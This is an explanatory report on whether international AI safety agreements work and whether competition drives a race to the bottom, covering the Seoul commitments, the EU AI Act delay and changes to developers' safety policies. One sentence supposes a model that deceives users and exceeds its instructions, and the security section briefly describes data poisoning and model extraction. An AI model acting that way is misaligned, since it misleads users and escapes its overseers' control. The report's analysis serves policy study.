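# The Effectiveness of International AI Governance Agreements and the Race-to-the-Bottom Concern

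## What international AI agreements are and what it means for one to work

International AI agreements are texts in which governments, public agencies or companies from several countries set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Most agreements about the dangers of the most advanced systems have been made since November 2023, when governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. Since then, cybersecurity agencies have issued joint guidelines, companies have made pledges to governments, and a European organisation has opened a treaty for signature. In November 2026, heads of government and chief executives jointly signed a declaration in Paris.

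One reason for such agreements is competition. A company that spends three months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that spends three weeks, and a country with strict rules may lose companies to a country with lax ones. If each relaxes its standards because the others have, or because they might, the result is a race to the bottom, in which all of them end up with lower standards than they would have chosen together. An agreement is supposed to ease that pressure by letting each party take care while expecting the others to do the same. Whether existing agreements do this is a question about cause and effect, which is easy to confuse with the simpler question of whether the signatories kept their promises.

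### Frontier developers, safety and security

Most of these texts concern frontier developers, the small group of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines the frontier as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The companies that made pledges in Seoul the next year used almost the same words. Because this definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, a model can fall behind the frontier within a year and remain just as dangerous.

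Safety practice is what a developer does to keep a model from causing serious harm, such as testing it, adding safeguards or delaying its release. Suppose a team has set aside three weeks to test whether a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. A rival then announces a launch for the following Friday. Managers cut the tests to four days, and the team drops the questions that need an outside biologist, so nobody at the company knows whether the model is safe.

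Security practice is what a developer does to protect a model, its weights and its systems from theft, tampering and attack. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A developer can cut corners on security in mundane ways. For example, if engineers find it slow to ask for approval each time they open the weights, a manager might give the whole team, including contractors, standing access.

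The two practices overlap because someone who steals the weights can try to remove the safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called cyber security an "essential pre-condition of AI system safety" in *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* (2023).

### Who promises what to whom

According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They resolved to identify AI risks together and to build policies in their own countries, "recognising our approaches may differ". The text sets no deadlines or penalties, and it would be hard for a government to break.

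The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), it is the first legally binding international treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is in use. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. Signatories can break a non-binding agreement, such as a declaration, guideline or commitment, without breaking the law.

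Signing a treaty is usually only a first step, because a state takes on the full obligations once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to the entry in Kris Yotam's wiki, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. By October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed it, but only the Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's record of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May 2026. The convention, which is the only binding text in this group, was therefore not yet in force.

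The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published a few weeks after Bletchley, advise developers on protecting AI systems from attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2023), which wrote them with the NCSC, describes their contents as recommendations. Twenty-three organisations put their seals on the guidelines. The developers they advise did not sign them, so a company can ignore the advice without breaking a promise.

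In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers made promises to governments, which AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls "voluntary commitments". Each developer promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which severe risks the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. The UK government's page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

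The Paris Declaration of November 2026 mixes these forms, with some promises made by policy makers, some by developers and some by both together with researchers. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is labelled a "diplomatic statement" and lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. The Élysée, as host, calls the same text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies. The table follows the Dutch list.

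| Instrument | Date | Signatories | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | No |
| Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | 27 November 2023 | 23 organisations from 18 countries | No |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Adopted 17 May 2024; first signatures 5 September 2024 | 20 states and the European Union by October 2026 | Yes, for those that ratify, once it enters into force |
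| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies; more joined later | No |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | No |

### From a signature to a lower risk

An international AI agreement makes people safer only through a series of steps, any of which can fail. Signing it has to lead to a national rule or a company policy, the rule or policy has to change what people in AI laboratories do, and that change has to lower the risk.

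The first step fails when a signatory adopts no policy after signing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, names six companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a safety framework. This failure is harder to see with states, because a declaration like Bletchley leaves each government to decide what policy, if any, follows from it. In the UK government's press release for the Seoul summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

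Even when a company has a policy, it may not change the company's conduct. The policy can be too vague to rule anything out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, credits five large developers with fuller frameworks but finds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A company can also rewrite its policy. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. The Seoul signatories allowed for such changes, provided they explain them publicly, and a revision may well tighten a policy. But a developer that can revise its own policy can always comply by loosening the policy instead of changing its conduct.

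The parties to an agreement may also not do what they promised. At Bletchley, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The last link, from compliance to lower risk, is the easiest to take for granted. A developer may run every test it promised and still miss the danger because the tests were the wrong ones. It may also test thoroughly before release, while the trouble starts earlier, when its own staff are already using the model. The developers who signed in Paris promised shutdown mechanisms that also cover training and internal use, which suggests that someone involved had considered this problem. Risky work may also move to a company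 that never signed.

An agreement that depends on three steps can be unlikely to work even when each step is fairly likely. If each has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given that the one before it did, all three happen about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). These figures are invented, and real agreements can also work in other ways. For example, an engineer may read the joint guidelines and fix something without any policy requiring it. Still, a signing ceremony is evidence only about the start of the process.

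### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches an agreement's terms, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or risk that would not have happened without the agreement. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala set out the difference in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000) and warned that high compliance may even indicate low effectiveness.

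Suppose developers pledge to run ten kinds of test on every new model. Company A already ran all ten and would have continued anyway, so it complies fully but the pledge has no effect on it. Company B used to run two, would have stayed at two without the pledge, and now runs six. It has breached the pledge, but the pledge has still added four tests to each of its new models. Anyone who cares about risk should be more pleased with that result than with Company A's compliance.

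Like Company A, three of the sixteen Seoul signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published detailed safety policies before they signed, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records. The UK government allowed for this in its press release, writing that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". For these three, the existence of a framework is no evidence that the Seoul commitments worked, though the commitments might still have affected the content of later versions.

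Older treaties offer starker examples. Raustiala writes that for most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway. Compliance was nearly perfect on paper, though Soviet officials appear to have falsified their figures, and it did very little for whales. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states met the terms of many environmental treaties because their factories had stopped running. Similarly, an AI developer that ran out of money and stopped training models would meet its safety pledges, but not because the pledges had changed its behavior.

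Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because they have drafted treaties that require little of them. Such treaties lack depth, which is how far an agreement requires its members to depart from what they would have done anyway. A good compliance record is close to guaranteed under a shallow agreement, so we learn almost nothing from it.

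The European Union's ratification of the Council of Europe convention shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agreement caused a policy. The Union declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to companies through its own AI Act, a regulation of 13 June 2024. It ratified the convention nearly two years after that date, so the ratification did not cause the regulation. But officials negotiated the two texts in the same years, and work on either may or may not have influenced the other.

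### The missing comparison

Measuring an agreement's effectiveness means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

Comparing conduct before and after an agreement is signed can miss some of its effects if people act early. In a government statement that the UK Parliament published after the Bletchley summit, ministers reported that they had used the months before the summit to encourage leading developers to publish their safety policies. Any effect of that encouragement came before anyone signed the declaration, so a study that measured changes from the signing date would treat those policies as already in place.

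It also goes wrong when several causes coincide. The Future of Life Institute credits five developers with fuller frameworks, and all five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had signed in Seoul. The institute, however, ties the updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. The laws may fully explain the updates, or the pledges may have made the laws easier to write. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped for this when he said in the Seoul press release that the pledges would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. In that case the pledges deserve some of the credit, but how much is unknown.

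Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign does not isolate an agreement's effect either. The companies most willing to sign are likely to be those that already intended to follow its terms, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues found in the research on treaties. The agreement can also affect companies that do not sign. They may copy the signatories because customers have come to expect a safety framework, or they may take advantage of the signatories' caution and release products sooner.

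Researchers who study older treaties can pool many cases. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary, reports that Hoffman and colleagues concluded that treaties outside trade and finance have often failed to achieve what their makers intended. Researchers have much less to study for frontier AI, with only a handful of texts, most of them less than three years old, and perhaps twenty companies.

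Competition also makes it harder to tell whether an agreement worked, because an agreement meant to prevent a race to the bottom can succeed without any visible change. Two developers might each test their models for six weeks both before and after an agreement. One never considered testing less. The other was about to cut its tests to three weeks to keep up with a rival, but held off because the rival had signed too. The agreement changed nothing at the first developer and preserved three weeks of testing per model at the second, but an outside observer would see no difference between them.

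## The race-to-the-bottom claim and the evidence for it

People who warn of a race to the bottom in AI often have two different races in mind. In one, governments loosen their rules to attract or keep companies, which is a form of regulatory competition. In the other, developers cut their own testing and safeguards to stay ahead of rivals. Either can happen without the other. For example, two developers under the same law can pressure each other into skipping tests even if no government changes its rules. A treaty that stopped countries from undercutting each other might not prevent this if the rules it protected left testing up to developers.

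An arms race is different from a race to the bottom. In an arms race, rivals compete to build more powerful technology, and they may or may not become careless. Two countries could invest heavily in more capable models and also spend more on safety every year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an arms race can nevertheless set off a race to the bottom. The paper focuses on a contest between the United States and China to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It argues that such a contest puts pressure on safety practices and their regulation.

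People also confuse free-riding with racing. A developer that reads other companies' published safety research and does none of its own is free-riding, and it might do so even if it had no competitors. Assuring it that everyone else will keep funding the research doesn't help, because that makes it easier to do none itself. But a developer that cuts its tests for fear of being overtaken might restore them if it learned that its rivals will test too.

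Finally, lower standards can be better. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) separates whether competition loosens rules from whether the result is bad. A country that copies its neighbour's looser rule may be dropping a rule that did no good. Competition is a race to the bottom only if the result is bad, but most statistical studies measure only whether standards fall together, which is much easier to observe.

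### The claim in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim goes roughly like this:

1. Care costs time or money.
2. When one party bears that cost, its rivals gain.
3. Companies or projects can move somewhere laxer, or a less careful rival can overtake them.
4. Each party expects the others to lower their standards.

So each party lowers its own.

How much the argument relies on the fourth premise depends on the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Its expectations about the other side make no difference, and a promise by the other side to hold back only gives it a chance to get 4 by racing.

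Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject those payoffs, arguing that racing raises catastrophic risks for the winner too and that being first may not bring the domination that advocates of racing expect. They say racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but nobody has grounds for that certainty, and racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If they are right, the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and an agreement that changed what each side expects could do a lot of good.

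For governments, the third premise depends on two conditions, which Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) set out in *Regulatory Races*, a survey of research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules. Firms must migrate in response to differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules to affect that migration. Carruthers and Lamoreaux conclude that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. More often, they find, rules stay different because domestic politics leads jurisdictions in different directions.

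### Environmental and labour rules

Governments have competed for factories much longer than for AI laboratories, so most of the evidence comes from pollution and labour law.

The cost of complying with environmental rules is modest in most industries. Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* cites the political scientist David Vogel, who found that only a handful of industries face costs high enough to make a rich country choose between competitiveness and clean air. But the paper also cites a study of American investment abroad in which lax rules attracted heavily polluting industries, though they made no significant difference to cleaner ones. Labour rules seem to affect investment too. Olney's *A Race to the Bottom?* (2013) found that foreign investment rose when countries weakened employment protection, and that the effect was larger for more mobile kinds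 of investment.

It is unclear which group frontier AI belongs to. A testing team's salaries are probably small compared with the cost of chips and electricity, which suggests that few developers would relocate to save them. A rule that delayed every release by three months would give them a stronger reason to move. Data centres are harder to move than model weights, which a company can copy to another country in an afternoon.

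Mobility may matter less than what officials believe about it. In a draft of *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) point out that a race can start even if investment doesn't respond to looser rules, so long as politicians think it does. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* analysed a survey of American state environmental managers and found them sensitive to the effects of their decisions on industry.

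The central question is whether governments weaken regulation when their competitors do. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) used annual data from 1985 to 2000 to test whether how strictly American states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste rules depended on enforcement in the states they compete with for investment. It clearly did. However, he did not find the lopsided response that a race to the bottom predicts, in which states weaken enforcement when their rivals do but ignore rivals that strengthen it. In his doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, Konisky (2007) reported that some states weakened their efforts under competition while others strengthened them.

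Konisky and Woods later examined 35 years of enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*. This time they found the lopsided pattern, and for mining it was stronger under Republican presidents. The two studies differ in length and in their mix of industries, so the later one does not simply overturn the earlier one. Still, the later study covers more years, and one of its authors had previously published the opposite finding.

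The best-known evidence on labour comes from *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), which used data on 135 countries over 17 years and found that countries tended to cut their labour standards when others did. The link was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak, and it was clearer in the enforcement of labour laws than in the laws themselves.

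In their 2011 draft, which used a somewhat different sample, they averaged the labour rights scores of all the other countries for each country and year, giving large economies more weight. They then tested whether a fall in that average went with a fall in the country's own score, using statistical methods meant to account for countries influencing each other at the same time. A drop of one standard deviation in the average went with a 3.8 per cent drop in the country's own score. This effect is small, but it could add up if every country responded to every other.

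Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, think that researchers were too quick to conclude that there was a race to the bottom. When standards in two countries move together, they may be rising rather than falling, and earlier studies did not separate the two directions. Those studies also did not measure well which countries compete with each other. If the product categories are broad enough, a timber exporter and a steel exporter count as competitors, though they are hardly close rivals.

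They therefore matched countries by the similarity and volume of their exports, and looked only at cases where the competitors' treatment of unions had worsened since the previous year. They used two datasets, one covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. In the first, the estimated effect was 0.004 with a standard error of 0.025, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second, it was slightly negative and also insignificant. They also tested for a regulatory chill, in which competition stops governments from raising standards, and found no evidence of one.

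This challenge is serious but limited in scope, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition between exporters and say that competition for investment would need its own analysis. Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for investment, so both studies could be right. A government that loosens its AI rules to attract a laboratory or a data centre is in the situation that Davies and Vadlamannati describe.

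The strongest evidence against a general race comes from counting changes in the law. Holzinger and Sommerer followed 17 environmental policies in 24 countries, most of them European, from 1970 to 2005. Governments changed a standard 918 times, and 865 of those changes made it stricter. Of the 53 that loosened it, 16 happened only because the European Union had changed how it measures car exhaust. Holzinger and Sommerer argue that standards mostly tightened because governments and industries that fear competition seek a common European standard, which spares companies from undercutting one another and lets national politicians blame the European Union for the result. Carruthers and Lamoreaux also find that when rules converge, deliberate harmonisation or imitation is more often the reason than competition.

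Counting laws can miss a race to the bottom, however, because a government that wants to please a company without annoying its voters can leave the law alone and send fewer inspectors. Most of the studies that find a race find it in enforcement. Exceptions include *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021), which traced the spread of American state laws that forbid environmental agencies to be stricter than federal law, and found that economic competition between states drove it. The pattern is still strong enough to affect where one should look for a race in AI regulation, since a regulator could keep a demanding testing rule on the books for years and never ask a developer for the results.

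### Where strict rules spread

Competition can also raise standards. In the classic case, California tightened its car emission standards and most American states quickly followed. The term "California effect" comes from Vogel's work on this case. As Holzinger and Sommerer explain it, California could apply its standards to cars made elsewhere, and getting a car licensed was so expensive that manufacturers wanted to do it only once. A manufacturer that already builds cars to the strict standard has little reason to oppose it in other states, and some reason to welcome it.

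The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar global process and called it the Brussels effect. According to the summary in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), companies that need access to the European market often adopt European rules even where those rules have no legal force. The same article objects that people read too much into this, because a company that conforms is managing a risk and may not think the rules are good. That seems right, so if Europe relaxes a rule, companies that followed it only to keep their access to the market can be expected to relax too.

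For AI to fit the pattern, a company must value the strictly regulated market enough to stay in it, and must find it cheaper to make one version of its product than two. The second condition holds for some rules but not others. A developer trains a model once and sells it almost everywhere, so if it tests the model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy European regulators, customers in Brazil get the same tested model. But it can easily switch off a feature for European users, or launch there a few months late. Rules about training and testing are therefore more likely than rules about features to affect products sold outside Europe.

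Researchers who study regulatory competition generally expect product standards to hold up better than standards for production processes, since a steel beam is the same whether or not the mill that made it polluted. But a government can make an AI model's entry to its market depend on how the developer tested it, which turns a rule about process into a condition of sale.

Before the European Union passed its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the Act would spread abroad, as companies changed the products they sell elsewhere and other governments copied the law. They thought product changes were especially likely at large American companies whose systems the Act would classify as high-risk.

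The early results are mixed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) compared chatbot providers' privacy policies and found that they still use the vocabulary of Europe's 2016 data-protection law. The AI Act had little visible effect on them. Only Mistral, a European company, mentioned it, and only in a supplementary document. However, an AI safety law may have little effect on privacy policies in particular, and 2025 was early to look for one.

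A better sign came in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices align with new legal requirements. It serves as both the safety document that California's frontier AI law requires and the public summary that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. The theory predicts this use of one document for two jurisdictions. The framework is weaker evidence that the rules changed what OpenAI does, since the company describes its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says that some of its internal practices already go beyond the law.

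Access to the European market also gives regulators less leverage than it used to. Perugini reports in *Europe's regulatory double bind* that the European Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under its competition rules for digital markets, and that President Trump announced a trade investigation the next day. When a company's home government responds to a fine by threatening tariffs, a regulator that enforces its rules risks a trade dispute as well as a conflict with the company.

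### Loosening AI rules to compete

In 2026 the European Union postponed a large part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final adoption of the change, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is built into another product. A Cypriot minister, speaking for the Council presidency, called this a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

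This looks like regulatory competition. Kevin Allison of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, writes that growing competition from the United States and China is driving Europe to make concessions it once resisted. There are at least two other possible explanations, one of which is that Europe wasn't ready. Perugini notes that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were due in April 2025 and still did not exist in June 2026. Without them, companies would have had to meet requirements that nobody had yet spelled out.

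The other explanation is pressure from Washington. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, cites American threats of high tariffs and European fears of a smaller American military presence. It also describes heavy lobbying by technology companies and support for deregulation from member states including Poland and Denmark. Perugini concludes that public sources cannot show how much each cause contributed.

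Why Europe loosened its rules matters for anyone designing an agreement. If it feared losing companies to laxer countries, a common rule binding every competitor would remove the reason to loosen them. If it was coerced by the threat of tariffs, it would need a trade deal or more willingness to resist. If the standards were simply late, it needed better project management to finish them on time.

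The law also loosens regulation less than the headlines suggest. It bans AI systems that generate nude images of real people without their consent, and it gives companies three months instead of six to start marking AI-generated content. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. The postponed rules are mainly about how people use AI, so the delay reveals little about whether governments are relaxing their regulation of frontier developers.

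The United States has a different reason to loosen regulation. Most frontier developers are already there, so it has little need to attract others from abroad. It wants its developers to advance faster than China's. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning an AI race. Companies use the same argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has opposed some AI rules, such as those on copyright, by saying they would hurt America's chances against China.

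Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States is relaxing its safeguards in response to something China only might do. That still counts as a race to the bottom, since the fear that a rival will cut safeguards can be enough to start one. Better information could slow this kind of race.

### What developers have done

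Experts take the race between AI developers seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states rush out unsafe systems to gain an advantage, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the top-rated risk. If current practices continue, the experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6 per cent. With practical countermeasures in place, they put it at 10 per cent or less, so they evidently think the risk can be reduced. These are opinions, however, and the companies' own decisions are better evidence.

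In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. In announcing it, OpenAI said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

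Fortune (2025) reported that critics seized on this clause, understandably, because it comes close to stating the fourth premise. The conditions limit the damage, and a company that followed them honestly could not drop its safeguards altogether. But if OpenAI's requirements stood at 10 on some scale and a careless rival released a model at 3, the last condition would permit anything above 3. The condition about overall risk might hold OpenAI to a higher level, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself and could reason that the rival's dangerous model has already done most of the harm. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected pressure from rivals, but it does not show that OpenAI would give in to it.

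OpenAI may also be rushing its safety reviews. The Decoder noted that the new framework arrived shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened these reviews since releasing GPT-4. Competition could explain the change, but so could the framework's reliance on automated tests, which take less time than human ones, and shorter reviews are worse only if they miss more problems.

Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest case so far. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's explanation that if one developer paused while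 others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor repeated. Firstpost quotes the company citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Here a developer lowered a standard and named its rivals as the reason, which is about as close to direct evidence of the mechanism as anyone is likely to get. It does not prove that competition was the whole cause. A company would be tempted to blame its rivals even if its real reason was the expense of pausing, because blaming them makes it look better. The two reasons are also hard to separate, since pausing is expensive largely because rivals carry on.

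Anthropic also appeals to more than its own interests, arguing that a lone pause could make the world less safe because careful developers would fall behind and lose their influence over how the technology develops. That may be true, but every developer that considers itself careful can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. The argument is at least consistent with wanting a common rule. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

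The policy's history also provides some evidence against a race to the bottom. GovAI writes that safety frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. So for a while, the careful developers seem to have influenced what the law required of everyone, much as California did with cars.

Competition for customers may also help keep a developer's standards up, even when rivals are close behind. If tests a month before launch show that a new model deceives its users and exceeds its instructions, the company might hold it back because it is a bad product, just as a car maker holds back a car with faulty brakes.

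Some buyers may pay extra for carefully made AI systems. Davies and Vadlamannati mention that customers might pay more for goods from a country that treats its workers well, and a hospital choosing an AI system has a more selfish motive to pay more for a carefully made one.

Customers have much less reason to pay for protections that benefit strangers. If a model serves its buyers well but would also help someone else make a pathogen, the buyers won't complain, and they might go to a rival during any extra weeks of testing.

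## Shared security guidance and what harmonising it does

Harmonisation means aligning the rules or guidance of several countries. Twenty-three cybersecurity agencies from 18 countries tried this for AI in November 2023, when they jointly issued the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*.

The agencies were worried about something close to a race to the bottom. They wrote that when AI development moves fast, security "can often be a secondary consideration". They also expected developers to build up a lot of technical debt, the extra work that engineers create for later by taking shortcuts now. They responded with non-binding advice, offered "as is". Seventeen outside organisations helped them write it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The advice covers every kind of AI system, as CISA noted at the time, so it applies to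 a bank's fraud filter as well as to a frontier model.

### The advice, stage by stage

The agencies divide the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

If a team decides at the design stage to use someone else's model, the agencies advise it to treat the file as untrusted code, scan it and open it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the file can do little damage. An attacker can hide commands in a model file that run as soon as an engineer loads it, so a start-up that downloads a free model without these precautions could give the attacker control of its servers.

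The agencies want companies to track versions of their data and models during development so that they can restore a clean copy. This helps against data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data to change what the model learns. If an attacker slips thousands of mislabelled emails into a spam filter's training data, the company can go back to a version from before the attack, provided it kept one.

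An attacker can copy much of what a deployed model does without breaking in, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The agencies therefore recommend controls on the interface through which users query the model. Such a control might flag an account that sends two million carefully varied questions over a weekend.

Once a system is in use, companies should monitor and log user inputs. Some attackers prepare an image that looks harmless at full size but shows something different when the system shrinks it for processing. With a log, investigators may be able to find that image and work out what went wrong.

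### Floors, ceilings and recognition

Countries can align their rules in several ways. Under minimum harmonisation, they agree on a floor, and each country may demand more. Under maximum harmonisation, the agreed rule is also a ceiling. For example, if France and other countries agree that outside experts must spend ten days attacking a model before its release, France could require twenty days under minimum harmonisation but not under maximum harmonisation.

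Countries can also keep different rules and accept compliance with each other's. Under mutual recognition, each country admits products that meet the other's rules. Equivalence is usually a one-sided decision in which a country judges that another's rules achieve the same result as its own and accepts compliance with them. It can later withdraw that decision.

The choice strongly affects the risk of a race to the bottom. A floor stops countries from undercutting each other below the agreed level but still lets one of them set stricter standards that others may follow, as California did with cars. A ceiling gives companies more certainty but rules out stricter standards. Mutual recognition can even start a race. If France requires a ten-day test but must admit any model that has passed a two-day test elsewhere, developers will take the shorter test, and French officials will question whether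 to keep theirs. Mutual recognition is therefore much safer between countries that have already agreed on a floor.

The 2023 guidelines come closest to minimum harmonisation, since any country can ask for more. But no country has to ask for anything.

### One developer and three test regimes

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model in three countries. Each requires its own test of how well the model and the systems around it resist attack, though the tests overlap heavily. In each country, the developer spends $400,000 and three weeks on core tests, $100,000 and one week on local tests, such as attacks in the national language, and $50,000 on a report. The same team does all the work, so the launch slips by twelve weeks, and each week of delay costs $300,000 in lost sales.

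The three countries then agree on a common core test and report. The developer runs the core test once and still runs all three local tests. It pays $50,000 for the report and $10,000 to file it in each country. These figures are invented to show where the savings come from.

| Cost | Three separate regimes | Common core test and report |
|---|---|---|
| Core tests | $1,200,000 | $400,000 |
| Local tests | $300,000 | $300,000 |
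| Reports and filing | $150,000 | $80,000 |
| Lost sales from delay | $3,600,000 (12 weeks) | $1,800,000 (6 weeks) |
| Total | $5,250,000 | $2,580,000 |

Harmonising the guidance halves the cost here, and the developer drops only duplicate work. Most of the saving comes from the shorter delay, which also matters most to a company worried about being overtaken. A ceiling on requirements that abolished the local tests would cut the total to $1,380,000, but then nobody would check how the model handles attacks in the three national languages.

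### Whether alignment relieves the pressure

The simplest argument for harmonised guidance is that it makes security precautions cheaper. Suppose the three countries only recommend the tests, so the developer is free to skip them, and that testing cuts the chance of a theft that would cost the developer $60 million by five percentage points. The tests are then worth $3 million to the developer. That is less than they cost before alignment but more than they cost afterwards, so the developer now gains by testing even if its rivals test nothing and nobody enforces the guidance.

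Shared guidance can change what developers do without the threat of penalties, but only if it lowers the cost of a practice from above its benefit to the developer to below it. This is most plausible for security, because a company suffers when someone steals its model. Tests that mainly protect people outside the company might be worth only $200,000 to it, and halving their cost would make no difference if they still cost more than that.

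A shared text may also help people inside companies. An engineer who wants two more weeks to lock down the weights can show her manager advice from 23 agencies rather than just her own opinion. Buyers can put the same questions to every supplier. But a developer can't learn from the text whether its rivals are following the advice, so if it expects them to cut corners, reading the text gives it little reason to change its mind.

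Supporters of harmonisation also argue that it removes the incentive for companies to move to a country with a laxer regulator, since the requirements are the same everywhere. This is a good argument for harmonising rules but a weak one for harmonising guidance, because a company can ignore guidance without moving.

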